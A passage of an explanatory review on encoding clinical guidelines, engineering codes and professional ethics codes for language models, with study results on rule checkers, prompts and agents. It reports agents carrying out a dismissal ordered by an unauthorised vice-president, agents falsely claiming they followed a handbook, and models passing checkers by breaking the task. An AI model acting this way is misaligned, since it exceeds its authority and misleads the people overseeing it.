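The system usually reached an action in fewer steps than the correct path required. Deng and colleagues see this as caution, and argue that it is safer to act early than to miss an urgent case. The short paths could also result from the tree's design. The most urgent questions come first and a single "yes" ends the search, so small errors can cause many unnecessary referrals even if the model has no tendency towards caution. For example, if a model wrongly answered "yes" to 5% of questions, and its errors were independent, about 40% of patients who should pass ten questions would leave the tree too early (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

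Unnecessary referrals also do harm. They lengthen waiting times, raise costs and expose patients to tests they don't need, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. A model that exits the tree early can also miss a more suitable action further down. A developer could reduce the problem by requiring the model to quote the words in the notes that support each "yes", or by asking all the questions before choosing an action.

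The log is the main advantage of this design. If the system wrongly refers the woman at the routine check-up, a reviewer can find the question the model got wrong and compare the answer with her notes. But the log doesn't show why the model answered as it did, and it is useful only if someone reads it. It will also look normal even if the tree itself is wrong.

The test has the same limitation, because a language model wrote the vignettes from the tree. If the tree had left out a warning sign, no vignette would have contained it, and the score would not have changed. For the simplest vignettes, the model also had instructions to name the diagnosis and leave out confusing symptoms, so real notes would probably be harder. Three clinicians reviewed ten vignettes for each guideline and found no major logical errors, but their review doesn't make the vignettes independent of the tree. In a fairer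 test, clinicians would write the vignettes from the original guideline without seeing the tree. The oncologists' vignettes for the NICE rules come closer to this.

### Should software or a model apply the rules?

The NICE rules and the question trees differ in too many ways to settle this by comparing their scores. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*. They had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 help write guideline rules as code, tested and reviewed the code themselves, and fixed it before the evaluation. They then gave the rule program and a small language model the same facts about lung cancer patients, including the correct disease stage. Both had to choose which of nine treatment scenarios applied.

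| Who chose the scenario | Exact scenario | Right group of scenarios | Exact scenario, metastatic cancer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% | 4.9% |
| Model with the guideline's entry rules added | 59.5% | 75.2% | 49.1% |
| Model that also reasoned step by step | 58.3% | 94.2% | 52.1% |
| Model with nine worked examples as well | 35.4% | 93.3% | 11.0% |
| Rule program | 79.9% | 94.2% | 86.8% |

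Giving the model the text of the rules helped a great deal. Asking it to reason helped it find the right group of scenarios but not the exact scenario, and the worked examples made it much worse at choosing the exact scenario. The rule program did best, especially for cancer that had spread.

The correct answers came from treatment plans that clinicians had written, so some of the program's apparent errors may be cases where a doctor had good reason to depart from the guideline. The models in the study were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and a leading model would presumably do better. But Zhang and colleagues found that leading models also failed mostly in cases where they first had to choose a pathway, so the weakness isn't confined to small models.

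Rules help less when a guideline leaves several options open. On a set of multiple-choice questions where that often happened, Lu and colleagues' system scored 69.7%, and the best of the methods that left the decision to the same model scored 69.4%. But the system needed only two calls to the model and about a second per case, while the other method, in which several copies of the model exchange responses, needed about 21 calls and two and a half minutes.

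A rule program's accuracy also depends on the facts it receives. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the program the same and gave it progressively worse input. It chose the exact scenario in 67.0% of cases when the model filled in a fixed form and software calculated the cancer's stage. This fell to 24.7% when the program received a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage. Even the better arrangement got the exact stage right for only 26.9% of the English records, compared with 2.2% when the model worked alone.

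For clauses with definite conditions, the evidence favours having the model fill in a form with a fixed set of answers, and having software count, compare values with thresholds and choose the branch. The form is also the best place for a human check. A doctor who would never read a page of ASP can see in a few seconds that the form has "back pain: yes" for a patient who has none.

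## Checking designs and software against engineering codes

In the clinical systems, the model supplied facts and a program chose the action. In engineering, a developer can let the model produce the design itself, because many standards set limits that a program can check the finished work against. The program sends any violations back to the model, which tries again.

### The loop, with a ramp as the example

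Suppose a model has to design a ramp up to a door 24 inches above the pavement. The American accessibility standard allows a slope of 1:12, and steeper ramps only for very short rises on cramped existing sites. A developer could write the rule like this, with lengths in inches:

```
def ramp_ok(rise, run, existing_and_cramped):
    if run >= 12 * rise:
        return True
    if existing_and_cramped:
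        return ((rise <= 6 and run >= 10 * rise) or
                (rise <= 3 and run >= 8 * rise))
    return False
```

The loop then has five steps:

1. **Generate.** The model proposes a rise of 24 and a run of 240. It returns them as labelled numbers, so the program doesn't have to find them in a paragraph.
2. **Check.** The slope is 1:10. Even on a cramped site, that is allowed only for a rise of up to 6 inches, so the ramp fails.
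3. **Explain.** The program sends back the slope, the limit and the shortfall: the run must be at least 288 inches, which is 48 more than proposed.
4. **Repair.** The model lengthens the run. The program then checks the whole design again, because a longer ramp may break a different rule.
5. **Stop.** The loop ends when no violations remain. If some remain after a fixed number of rounds, the design goes to an engineer.

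The error message should also specify what the model must not change. If the model cut the rise to 20 inches, the slope would be exactly 1:12 and the ramp would pass, but it would end four inches below the door.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, built a loop of this kind for beams, trusses and frames. A model chooses the dimensions and materials, and conventional engineering software calculates how the structure behaves under load. A checker then compares the results with limits from Chinese design codes. For example, a simple beam may sag by at most 1/250 of its span, or 24 mm for a 6-metre beam. If the software calculates 29 mm, the model receives feedback that the sag is 21% over the limit and that the beam should be deeper or of a stronger material and must not get smaller. The model has up to ten rounds to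 fix the design.

| Structure | Cases | Passed without the loop | Passed with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beams | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beams | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beams | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Trusses | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frames | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |

Across all 44 cases, the pass rate rose from 56.8% to 98.6%. Splitting the work among several model agents without the loop gave the same 56.8% as a single prompt. The few remaining failures were all frames with the wrong layout, which the model could not fix by resizing the parts. The system marked those designs as failed and left them to the engineer.

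The same checker guided the repairs and judged the results, so 98.6% is the share of designs that passed the programmed checks. It does not account for any requirements left out of the program. Luo and colleagues separately tested the calculations against textbook formulas and other software and found errors of at most 3%.

They also tested the system on nine of the cases with one part removed at a time. Without the repair step, the pass rate fell from 100% to 71.1%. Without the text of the relevant clauses, it stayed at 100%. This is a weak test of whether rule text helps, because the system looked up that text only after one type of failure and the error messages already contained the limits. Still, a developer working with numerical limits should probably get the error messages right before adding more of the standard to the prompt.

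### Turning building regulations into checkers

Someone has to write the checker first, and some rules are much harder to program than others. *Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development* (Solihin and Eastman, 2015) sorts building rules into four classes by what a checker needs to apply them. BIM (building information modelling) uses a three-dimensional digital model that also stores data about each part of the building. The examples in this table are illustrations.

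| Class | What the checker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data already in the model | The fire rating entered for a door |
| 2 | A value it can easily calculate from those data | A ramp's slope |
| 3 | A new structure built from the data, such as a map of walking routes | The walking distance from the far corner of a flat to its front door |
| 4 | Proof that the designer's solution works | Whether people can get out before smoke fills a hall |

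A rule that looks easy can still be hard to check. In Singapore, a parking bay must be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, point out that an architect may draw the bay as a solid block, as painted lines or as an object with a typed-in width, which may be out of date. If a column sticks into the bay, none of the four measuring methods they considered gives the unobstructed width.

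Language models wrote checkers for ten rules from Singapore's codes of practice. For each rule, an expert drew a flow chart and labelled the parts of a sample building with the correct verdicts. The parking chart first sends back bays with an invalid type or storey name as modelling errors (ALERT) and exempts bays on upper storeys (NA). A bay 10 metres or more in either direction is probably a drawing mistake, so it goes to a person (MANUAL_CHECK). The program then checks the dimensions of the remaining bays and returns PASS or FAIL. A basement bay of 2.3 by 5.0 metres would fail because it is too narrow.

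One model agent planned the program, another wrote it, and a third ran it on the sample building and reported the errors, for up to 30 rounds. Anand and colleagues then ran the program on a second building and scored it by dividing the number of correct verdicts by the number of parts that either the expert or the program had labelled. Skipping a part the expert labelled therefore lowers the score as much as getting it wrong. For example, if the expert labels four bays and the program gets three right but skips the fourth, it scores 75%.

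| How the model worked | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Ran its program on the building, without the expert's verdicts | 66.3% | 47.5% |
| Also saw its score against the expert's verdicts | 57.3% | 17.2% |
| Saw the score and split the work among three agents in a fixed order | 95.4% | 55.6% |

More feedback made these two models worse until the work was divided up. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, scored 94.7% with the feedback alone and 97.6% with three agents. These figures may be somewhat inflated because the paper reports the best-scoring version of each program and seems to choose it by its score on the second building. This favours methods that write many versions.

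The expert who understands the rule usually cannot read hundreds of lines of geometry code, and the programmer may not know the rule's purpose. Anand and colleagues address this by having the expert review the flow chart and the verdicts on individual parts. This seems sensible as long as the sample building includes awkward cases such as the column.

Smaller models can struggle even to outline a checker. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to list the functions a checker would need, leaving programmers to fill them in. One clause in Singapore's fire code sets a 20-metre limit on the walking distance from any point in a flat to its entrance. For this one-sentence clause, the model at first invented more than fifteen functions that were not in the working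 program. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of invented functions per rule from 21.6 to 18.6. This count also penalises sound outlines that differ from the working program, but a programmer would clearly still have a lot to delete.

A system can be highly accurate on a narrow set of rules. Shi and colleagues cite an older system, by Zhang and El-Gohary, that found 98.7% of the violations of one chapter of the 2009 International Building Code, and 87.6% of the violations it reported were real.

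### A rule from a coding standard

Software engineers already have checkers for many of their standards. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) publishes rules for C and C++ in safety-critical systems such as cars and aircraft, and programs called static analysers check code for violations without running it.

In early 2025, Umer asked five free chatbots for checksum code that was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++ (*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, 2025). A checksum is a number that shows whether data changed in transit. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and an analyser found 13 to 67 violations in each. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile.

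One of ChatGPT's violations concerned Rule 5-0-10 of the 2008 edition. C++ silently converts a small whole number to a larger type before shifting its bits to the left. Under the rule, the programmer must convert the result back at once. ChatGPT had written:

```
return static_cast<std::uint16_t>((sum2 << 8U) | sum1);
```

This line combines the shifted number with another before converting anything back. Umer gave ChatGPT the line and the text of the rule, and it added the missing conversion:

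```
return static_cast<std::uint16_t>(
    static_cast<std::uint16_t>(sum2 << 8U) | sum1);
```

Both versions give the same answer here, because earlier lines keep `sum2` at 254 or less. The shifted value is therefore at most 254 × 256 = 65,024, which fits in 16 bits. Fixing this violation doesn't fix a bug, so a fall in violations doesn't always mean a fall in bugs. The rule still makes sense, because it saves a reviewer from doing that arithmetic for every shift in a large program.

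### Violations before and after

Models do better when told which rules they tend to break. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested this with four models on 26 tasks, using short instructions about each model's three, five or ten most frequent violations. Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026), in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, instead gave small models the output of checking tools along with examples of earlier repairs. Those tools checked for security defects rather than MISRA violations.

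| Study | What the model received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* | Short rule instructions | 23–29 violations per 1,000 lines | 44–83% fewer |
| Sriram and colleagues, CodeLlama 7B | Checker output and past repairs | 49% security defect rate | 19% |
| Sriram and colleagues, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Checker output and past repairs | 35% security defect rate | 15% |

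The two studies counted different things, so comparing them cannot show whether rule text or checker output works better. An advisory rule against the standard names for integer types dominated the initial MISRA violations, so a model could reduce its count substantially by changing a naming habit. Violations of rules that the instructions didn't mention also fell, which suggests a wider effect. However, significantly fewer programs passed their functional tests in two of the test conditions.

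### Passing the checker without improving the code

Checker output is most useful when the model can fix the problem where it occurs, as with the missing conversion. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) found that guidance helped most with rules that have a local fix. When an alert contradicted the task, models tended to follow the alert and break the program, much as a model might shorten the ramp's rise to pass a check. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such alerts before the model sees them.

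The violations a checker reports can also come from code the model didn't write. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), one model-written module failed because the checker reported violations of required MISRA rules. The human-written version failed in the same way when the check included the shared files that both versions relied on, but was clean when those files were excluded. Running the checker on the existing code first would help identify such violations. Otherwise, the loop may prompt the model to repair files it should not change.

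*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compares a feedback loop driven by an analyser with a simpler method that uses the same number of model calls to write several programs and keep the best one. The loop did better only on the analyser's own counts, and a model judge rated its code lower for every model tested. The study was about general code quality. Under MISRA, passing the analyser is part of the job, so the loop has a clearer use there, but the developer still needs functional tests and a human review.

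In *Generation and Verification*, a study by the car-parts company AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) gave models simplified rules inspired by automotive standards and counted violations with text-pattern checkers. The generated C code scored better than code AUMOVIO's engineers had already shipped. The researchers attribute this to what the checkers measure and do not claim that the models write better code. They had left out every rule that required following data through a program or understanding what the code means, and an experienced engineer may handle those rules well.

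Developers could also run the checker themselves, on any code. In a two-week trial with nine developers, it was the most used of the assistant's three tools, ahead of those for writing and editing code. Letting developers run the checker separately is worth copying, because whether code gets checked then doesn't depend on the model that wrote it.

### Clauses that stay out of reach

Performance-based clauses state a result and leave the method to the designer. The purpose of a corridor rule, for example, may be that a person can pass through unobstructed. A program can measure the corridor, but Anand and colleagues argue that no fixed set of measurements captures this purpose for every layout. Engineers can sometimes simulate the result, for instance by modelling an evacuation, but they still have to choose the assumptions and decide how much risk is acceptable.

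A program can't directly check a clause that requires "good engineering practice" because the phrase sets no measurable criterion. A company can write down what it considers good practice and have the program check for that, as it could with any other vague term, but the program then enforces the company's interpretation of the clause.

Some standards leave the details to other standards. DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, requires developers to follow a defined coding standard but does not prescribe a programming language or style. A model given only DO-178C would therefore be required to follow a coding standard without having its rules. The developer has to add the chosen standard and specify its edition, since there may be more than one. MISRA C++, for example, has editions from 2008 and 2023.

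Duties of professional judgement are the hardest to turn into specifications. A checker can report that a frame still fails after ten rounds, but an engineer has to decide whether to redesign it, question the brief or refuse the job. Codes of ethics deal with these decisions, and there is some evidence on whether reading one changes what people do.

### Does a code of ethics change what developers decide?

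McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven vignettes and, for each, chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

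The code made no statistically significant difference in any vignette, for students or professionals. In one, a developer could either copy company data onto a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who had not.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In another vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others, and even that gap was not significant after correcting for the number of vignettes tested. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered at the company, so the result is little evidence of whether a code is better than no mention of ethics. Earlier studies in other fields, which McNamara and colleagues review, had mixed results on whether codes help.

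Knowing about a real case was linked to a clearer difference. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced cars' emissions only during inspections. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal was willing to write software that cheats a test, while some of the other students were. Students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with, but the finding is some reason to try adding a real case and its consequences to a clause.

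## Putting the code in the system prompt

The software developers in that experiment read the ACM code once and then decided eleven cases. A model with a code in its system prompt processes it again with every request, and trying a different version takes little work. Someone still has to decide how much of the code to include, how to word it, and what the model should do when the code conflicts with its other instructions.

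### Three ethical texts on 800 medical questions

*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 800 medical ethics questions. Each model answered them with no ethical text in the prompt, with the American Medical Association's (AMA) principles, with World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI for health, and with a short safety prompt built on "first, do no harm". The researchers call these texts constitutions, though they did not train any models on them. Half the questions were clinical dilemmas that Claude drafted from reference cases and the researchers filtered by hand. The other half came from MedEthicsQA, a public dataset whose questions call more for discussion than for decisions.

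The rubric has twelve criteria, three for each of four principles: autonomy (the patient's right to choose), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (helping the patient) and justice (treating people fairly). The other nine models judged each answer, giving 2 if it met a criterion explicitly, 1 if it did so partly or only by implication, and 0 if it did not. These are the average scores on the clinical dilemmas:

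| Text in the prompt | Mean of ten models | Lowest-scoring model | Phi-4 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 1.52 | 1.58 | 1.57 |
| AMA principles | 1.72 | 1.54 | 1.76 | 1.67 |
| WHO guidance | 1.73 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| "Do no harm" | 1.65 | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1.45 |

The gains are small on average, but results vary widely between models. The WHO text was the best choice for eight of the ten models, but it made Llama-3-8B much worse on all four principles, including beneficence, which hardly changed in most other models. A drop on all four at once looks more like poor or evasive answers than a change of ethical priorities. The same text slightly raised that model's score on MedEthicsQA, so a developer who had tested only discussion questions would have missed the problem.

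The "do no harm" prompt raised the non-maleficence score of only five models and lowered the autonomy score of eight, so sounding safe is not a good reason to trust a text.

### Choosing a text for each model

Since no text suited every model, Yang and colleagues propose a selection rule:

1. Test the model with each text and with none.
2. Discard any text that lowers one of the four principle scores by more than 0.1.
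3. From the rest, take the text with the highest score on whatever the developer cares about most.

Using no text always passes the second step, so the developer can fall back on it. For Llama-3-8B, the rule keeps the AMA text. It discards the WHO text because the justice score fell from 1.30 to 1.04, and the "do no harm" prompt because the autonomy score fell from 1.52 to 1.32.

With this rule, the mean on the dilemmas was 1.77 and the lowest model scored 1.67, exactly the results of choosing the best text for each model in hindsight. The researchers chose the texts and measured the result on the same scores, so this match is limited evidence for the rule. The rule again picked the best text for each of three new models, but the WHO text was best or tied for best in all those cases, so always using it would have worked just as well.

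The trial with fewer dilemmas is more useful in practice. With 30 dilemmas, the rule picked the same text as with 400 about 90% of the time, and the worst mistake lowered the overall score by less than 0.02. With ten, a mistake could lower it by almost 0.1. Thirty dilemmas under four conditions require 120 answers, few enough for a developer to repeat the trial whenever the model changes.

### Better conduct or better talk?

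An answer can score higher on this rubric without giving better advice. For many of the criteria, an answer gets full marks only if it explicitly "considers", "emphasizes" or "attends to" something. One criterion gives credit for grounding the advice in guidelines, principles or evidence. Suppose a patient refuses a blood transfusion and two answers advise the doctor to respect the refusal. If one also names the principle of autonomy and cites a guideline, it will probably score higher, although the patient's treatment is the same.

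Citations alone can't explain the gains, though. The citation criterion counts towards beneficence, and the 0.13 rise in Phi-4's beneficence score with the AMA text accounts for only about 0.03 of its overall gain of 0.18. Autonomy and justice contributed most, and those gains could reflect different recommendations or just extra sentences. Human scoring can't show which, because people who apply the same rubric would reward the same extra sentences. The panel's scores correlated with those of three human annotators at 0.76, close to the annotators' agreement with one another (0.79). None of the ten models was a frontier model, so the size of the effect on the best current assistants is unknown.

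In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) measured what models recommend separately from how they justify it. They used 24 professional and regulatory documents to work out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security. The same value can require different things in different professions. A doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would itself seriously harm the patient, while a lawyer's duty of honesty is owed first to the court.

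Twelve models answered 107 scenarios based on these rules, ten times each. Their recommendations matched the professional rule 95.9% of the time, but only 46.1% of the answers used the relevant professional framework to justify them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so most often (76.9%) and Gemma 2 27B least often (25.6%). The average varied by judge, with one of the three model judges putting it at 29% and another at 51%. Still, models often do what a code requires without mentioning it. A prompt that made every model cite the code could therefore leave most of their recommendations unchanged.

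The 95.9% seems inconsistent with the test by Anichkov and colleagues, where two-thirds of answers conflicted with the code. The likely reason is that the model is asked what to do in these scenarios, whereas in that test it is asked for something that breaches the code. A model may know that a statement should list each charge and still write a single total when someone requests it. The 95.9% also calls for caution because no professional from the four fields checked the scenarios.

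A second set of scenarios suggests that a prompt might need to spell out whether the stakes change what a rule requires. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi varied how serious the consequences were while keeping the applicable rule the same. On medical honesty, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer every time when the stakes were high and 8.8% of the time when they were low. Gemma 3 27B kept medical confidences in 92.5% of low-stakes answers but only 30.0% of high-stakes ones, although neither version was serious enough to permit disclosure. Naming the profession changed the results by just one percentage point.

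A prompt containing only "you are assisting a doctor" will therefore probably have little effect. It would make more sense to state that the duty to be open about mistakes covers minor ones, and to specify how serious a danger must be before the model may suggest breaking a confidence.

### How many clauses a prompt can hold

A developer who pastes in a whole code gives the model many instructions at once. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as words to include or avoid. These are the shares of essays that met every rule:

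| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

A model that rarely breaks any single rule will still often break at least one when there are many. Claude Sonnet 5 kept all 40 rules 24% of the time. If breaches were independent, it would have kept each rule 96.5% of the time (0.965⁴⁰ ≈ 0.24). The same calculation gives 99.4% for ten rules, so the model also became less reliable on each rule as the list grew.

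Despite these results, a code of 80 clauses won't necessarily fail on every answer. A request to a lawyer's assistant may involve only two or three clauses, whereas all of Eliav's rules applied to every essay. The difficulty of the rules also matters, so a developer can't look up a safe number of clauses. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) combined more varied constraints, including safety boundaries and required reasoning structures, and twelve of fifteen models fell below 50% success with three constraints or fewer.

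A long list can also change how a model applies each clause. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six model judges apply 57 rules to 500 conversations. The rules were simplified from OpenAI's specification for its own models. The judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full list than when they saw each rule alone. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

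The verdict on the whole list contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80% with all 57. Part of that increase is expected because more checks give more chances for error. A judge that wrongly reported a breach in 2% of separate checks would report at least one in 68% of conversations after 57 checks. The separate verdicts may therefore be too strict in some cases, and the study can't establish which verdicts are right. Requiring the judges to go through the rules one by one made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.

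For a short code, the full text is a reasonable start. For a longer one, it seems better to include only the clauses relevant to the assistant's work, each with its definitions and exceptions. A summary saves space but tends to lose those exceptions. According to *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), rewriting a set of instructions once, in advance, helps smaller models but is unnecessary for the strongest, so a developer using a leading model has little reason to risk a paraphrase.

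### Wording, order and examples

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four wordings of one instruction, which required a programming agent to put a certain comment in every Python function it added or changed. The researchers placed the instruction at the end of real projects' instruction files and counted the sessions in which the agent fully complied.

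| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment …" | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify …" | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify … without …" | 70.7% | 17.3% |

Two open models stayed below 21% with every wording. The direct form looks safest, but one of them did better when the instruction included a reason. The researchers also tried only one sentence of each kind.

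Most usable clauses in a code are conditional, and a developer can remove a condition only if it always holds for the assistant. In this experiment the "if" was unnecessary, because the agent had to add the comment whenever it wrote a function. If the assistant only writes to adults aged 65 or over, the benzodiazepine clause can start with "Raise tapering".

Putting exceptions inside the clause or in a separate section may also affect a model's verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, moved the exceptions in a safety policy to a section at the top. Three annotators checked that the meaning was unchanged. The move still reversed 2.7 to 9.1% of the verdicts of four small model judges, on top of those that changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, showed no such excess.

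The study doesn't show which position produces better verdicts, and it tested judges rather than assistants. It also used short policies, not documents with hundreds of clauses. But its results are a good reason to rerun the tests after any reorganisation, even one that changes no content. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes changed 2.5 to 10.5% of verdicts, though some of those would have changed on a rerun anyway. Professional codes are full of such details, which a developer can keep in the project's records instead of the prompt.

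There is no general answer on order or layout. Eliav compared headings and bullets, plain text, prose and tables, and found that none was consistently best. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's adherence by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an experiment in which neither the length of the instruction file nor the position of a rule made any difference. But *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes work in which models followed instructions less well as a conversation grew longer, and repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored adherence to 90–100%. Repeating the few clauses that matter most is therefore worth trying.

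Worked examples also need testing, since they helped with the NICE rules but worsened a small model's choices in the lung cancer study. The most informative examples are probably pairs of cases on opposite sides of a boundary, like the long-term and short-term lorazepam users described earlier.

### When the policy departs from the model's habits

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 model judges safety policies that differed from common practice. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject counted as unsafe. On one set of prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%. With the ordinary policy, they were about as accurate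 as with no policy.

The judges could understand the instructions, since most did well under an absurd policy that made only ball sports unsafe. When the researchers kept the two unusual policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges followed the policies more than twice as well. The trouble seems to come from habits that safety training attached to the word "safe".

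Weng and colleagues' judges, by contrast, changed 32 to 71% of their verdicts when a lenient policy replaced a strict one, nearly all in the right direction. The lenient policy covered the same kinds of risk and only raised the threshold. One of Alloula and colleagues' two policies changed which subjects counted as unsafe, and the other lowered the threshold so far that neutral information counted too. Models may follow a moderate change of threshold more readily than a policy that contradicts what they already classify as harmful. But the studies also differed in other ways, since Weng and colleagues' judges assessed what agents did and the others mainly assessed what users asked.

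Many clauses in a professional code match what models already do, so adding them may change little. The developer should concentrate on the clauses that differ from models' usual behavior. A drug clinic's guideline might call for frank advice about doses, which a model's safety training may discourage. Describing the task ("list the dose limits from the clinic's table") may work better than calling the advice safe or ethical, though this is an inference from judges and nobody seems to have tested it with a professional code.

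### Which instruction prevails

A code in the system prompt has only the authority of the developer who put it there. The company that made the model has its own rules, some of which it treats as absolute, and a profession's code can't override those. If a required clause conflicts with them, the developer needs a different model or a person to do that task. The other conflicts can be settled in the prompt, and Liao and colleagues found that making the relations between rules explicit reduced inconsistent verdicts. These instructions are illustrations:

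| Conflict | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Two clauses of the code | "Keep client information confidential. You may suggest disclosure to prevent a death that is reasonably certain." |
| The code and the developer's style rules | "List every charge, even if the statement exceeds the length limit." |
| The code and the user's request | "If the user asks for a single total, write the itemised statement and explain why in one sentence." |
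| The code and a message the model reads | "Only the two people named here can authorise a dismissal. Ignore approval from anyone else." |
| No clause covers the case | "Explain that the code does not cover this and refer the user to the compliance officer." |

An agent may follow an immediate request even when it conflicts with a clear rule. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The agents had to open the handbook themselves, which is harder than following a code in the system prompt. In July 2026, the best of thirty model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 23.5%. In an earlier round, allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the leading models' scores, but the missed requirement was often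 an approval or a hold.

One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss someone, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt it searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead. Agents that failed nearly always reported that they had followed the handbook, so a developer shouldn't accept a model's own account as evidence that it did.

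Other studies also find that giving an agent a rule doesn't ensure that it follows the rule. Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) ran 15,571 customer-support conversations in *Context2Agent Bench*, and most failures occurred even though the agent already had the rule it needed. Gaps in the written policy caused severe failures in every model, which is why the last row of the table matters. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a test of whether programming agents follow open-source projects' rules about AI contributions. None of the four models followed the rules that required them to decline the work, even with the exact text in the prompt.

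For actions that go through software, the developer can enforce the clause outside the model. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a policy that required agents to offer a customer a service credit before paying a refund. In each of three set-ups, the agents retrieved the policy in all 30 trials but recorded the offer in only 14 to 20. Another version of the system blocks the refund until the earlier steps are on record. A block like this can't improve the wording of a letter or a deed, so clauses about what a text must contain still depend on the prompt and on someone checking the result.

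## Retrieving the guideline passage that applies

A national body's guidelines are far too long for a system prompt. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches 300 NICE guidelines, which total nearly three million words. With retrieval, the model reads only a few passages for each request.

Someone first has to turn the guidelines into clean text, cut them into passages and label them. Errors at this stage are easy to overlook, because a model can write a fluent answer from a damaged passage.

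### Cleaning the text and converting the tables

Software that extracts text from a PDF picks up page headers and references, and it may read straight across two columns. It can also lose the layout that shows what a line applies to. NICE's thyroid guideline lists two groups for whom doctors should consider two hormone tests: adults with suspected pituitary disease, and children and young people. A line below the list adds a third test if one of the results is low. The line applies to both groups, but only its indentation shows this. Lewis and colleagues used a model judge that read the line as applying only to children and marked down a correct answer about adults. Adding "for both groups" to the line would probably have prevented the mistake.

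Tables are harder, because a cell means little without its headings. In a table of drug interactions, "avoid" is useless unless the reader knows which two drugs it refers to. A developer can rewrite each row as a sentence that repeats the headings. Similarly, a developer can rewrite each route through a flowchart as a sentence that states all its conditions.

*Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models* (Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested GPT-4 Turbo on 20 questions about a European hepatitis C guideline, each asked five times. Ten questions drew on the main text, five on tables, and five described a patient. Two liver specialists marked an answer correct only if everything in it was accurate.

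| What the model received | All questions | Main text | Tables | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 43% | 62% | 28% | 20% |
| Raw text from the PDF | 67% | 86% | 44% | 52% |
| Text without headers and references, tables as data files | 78% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
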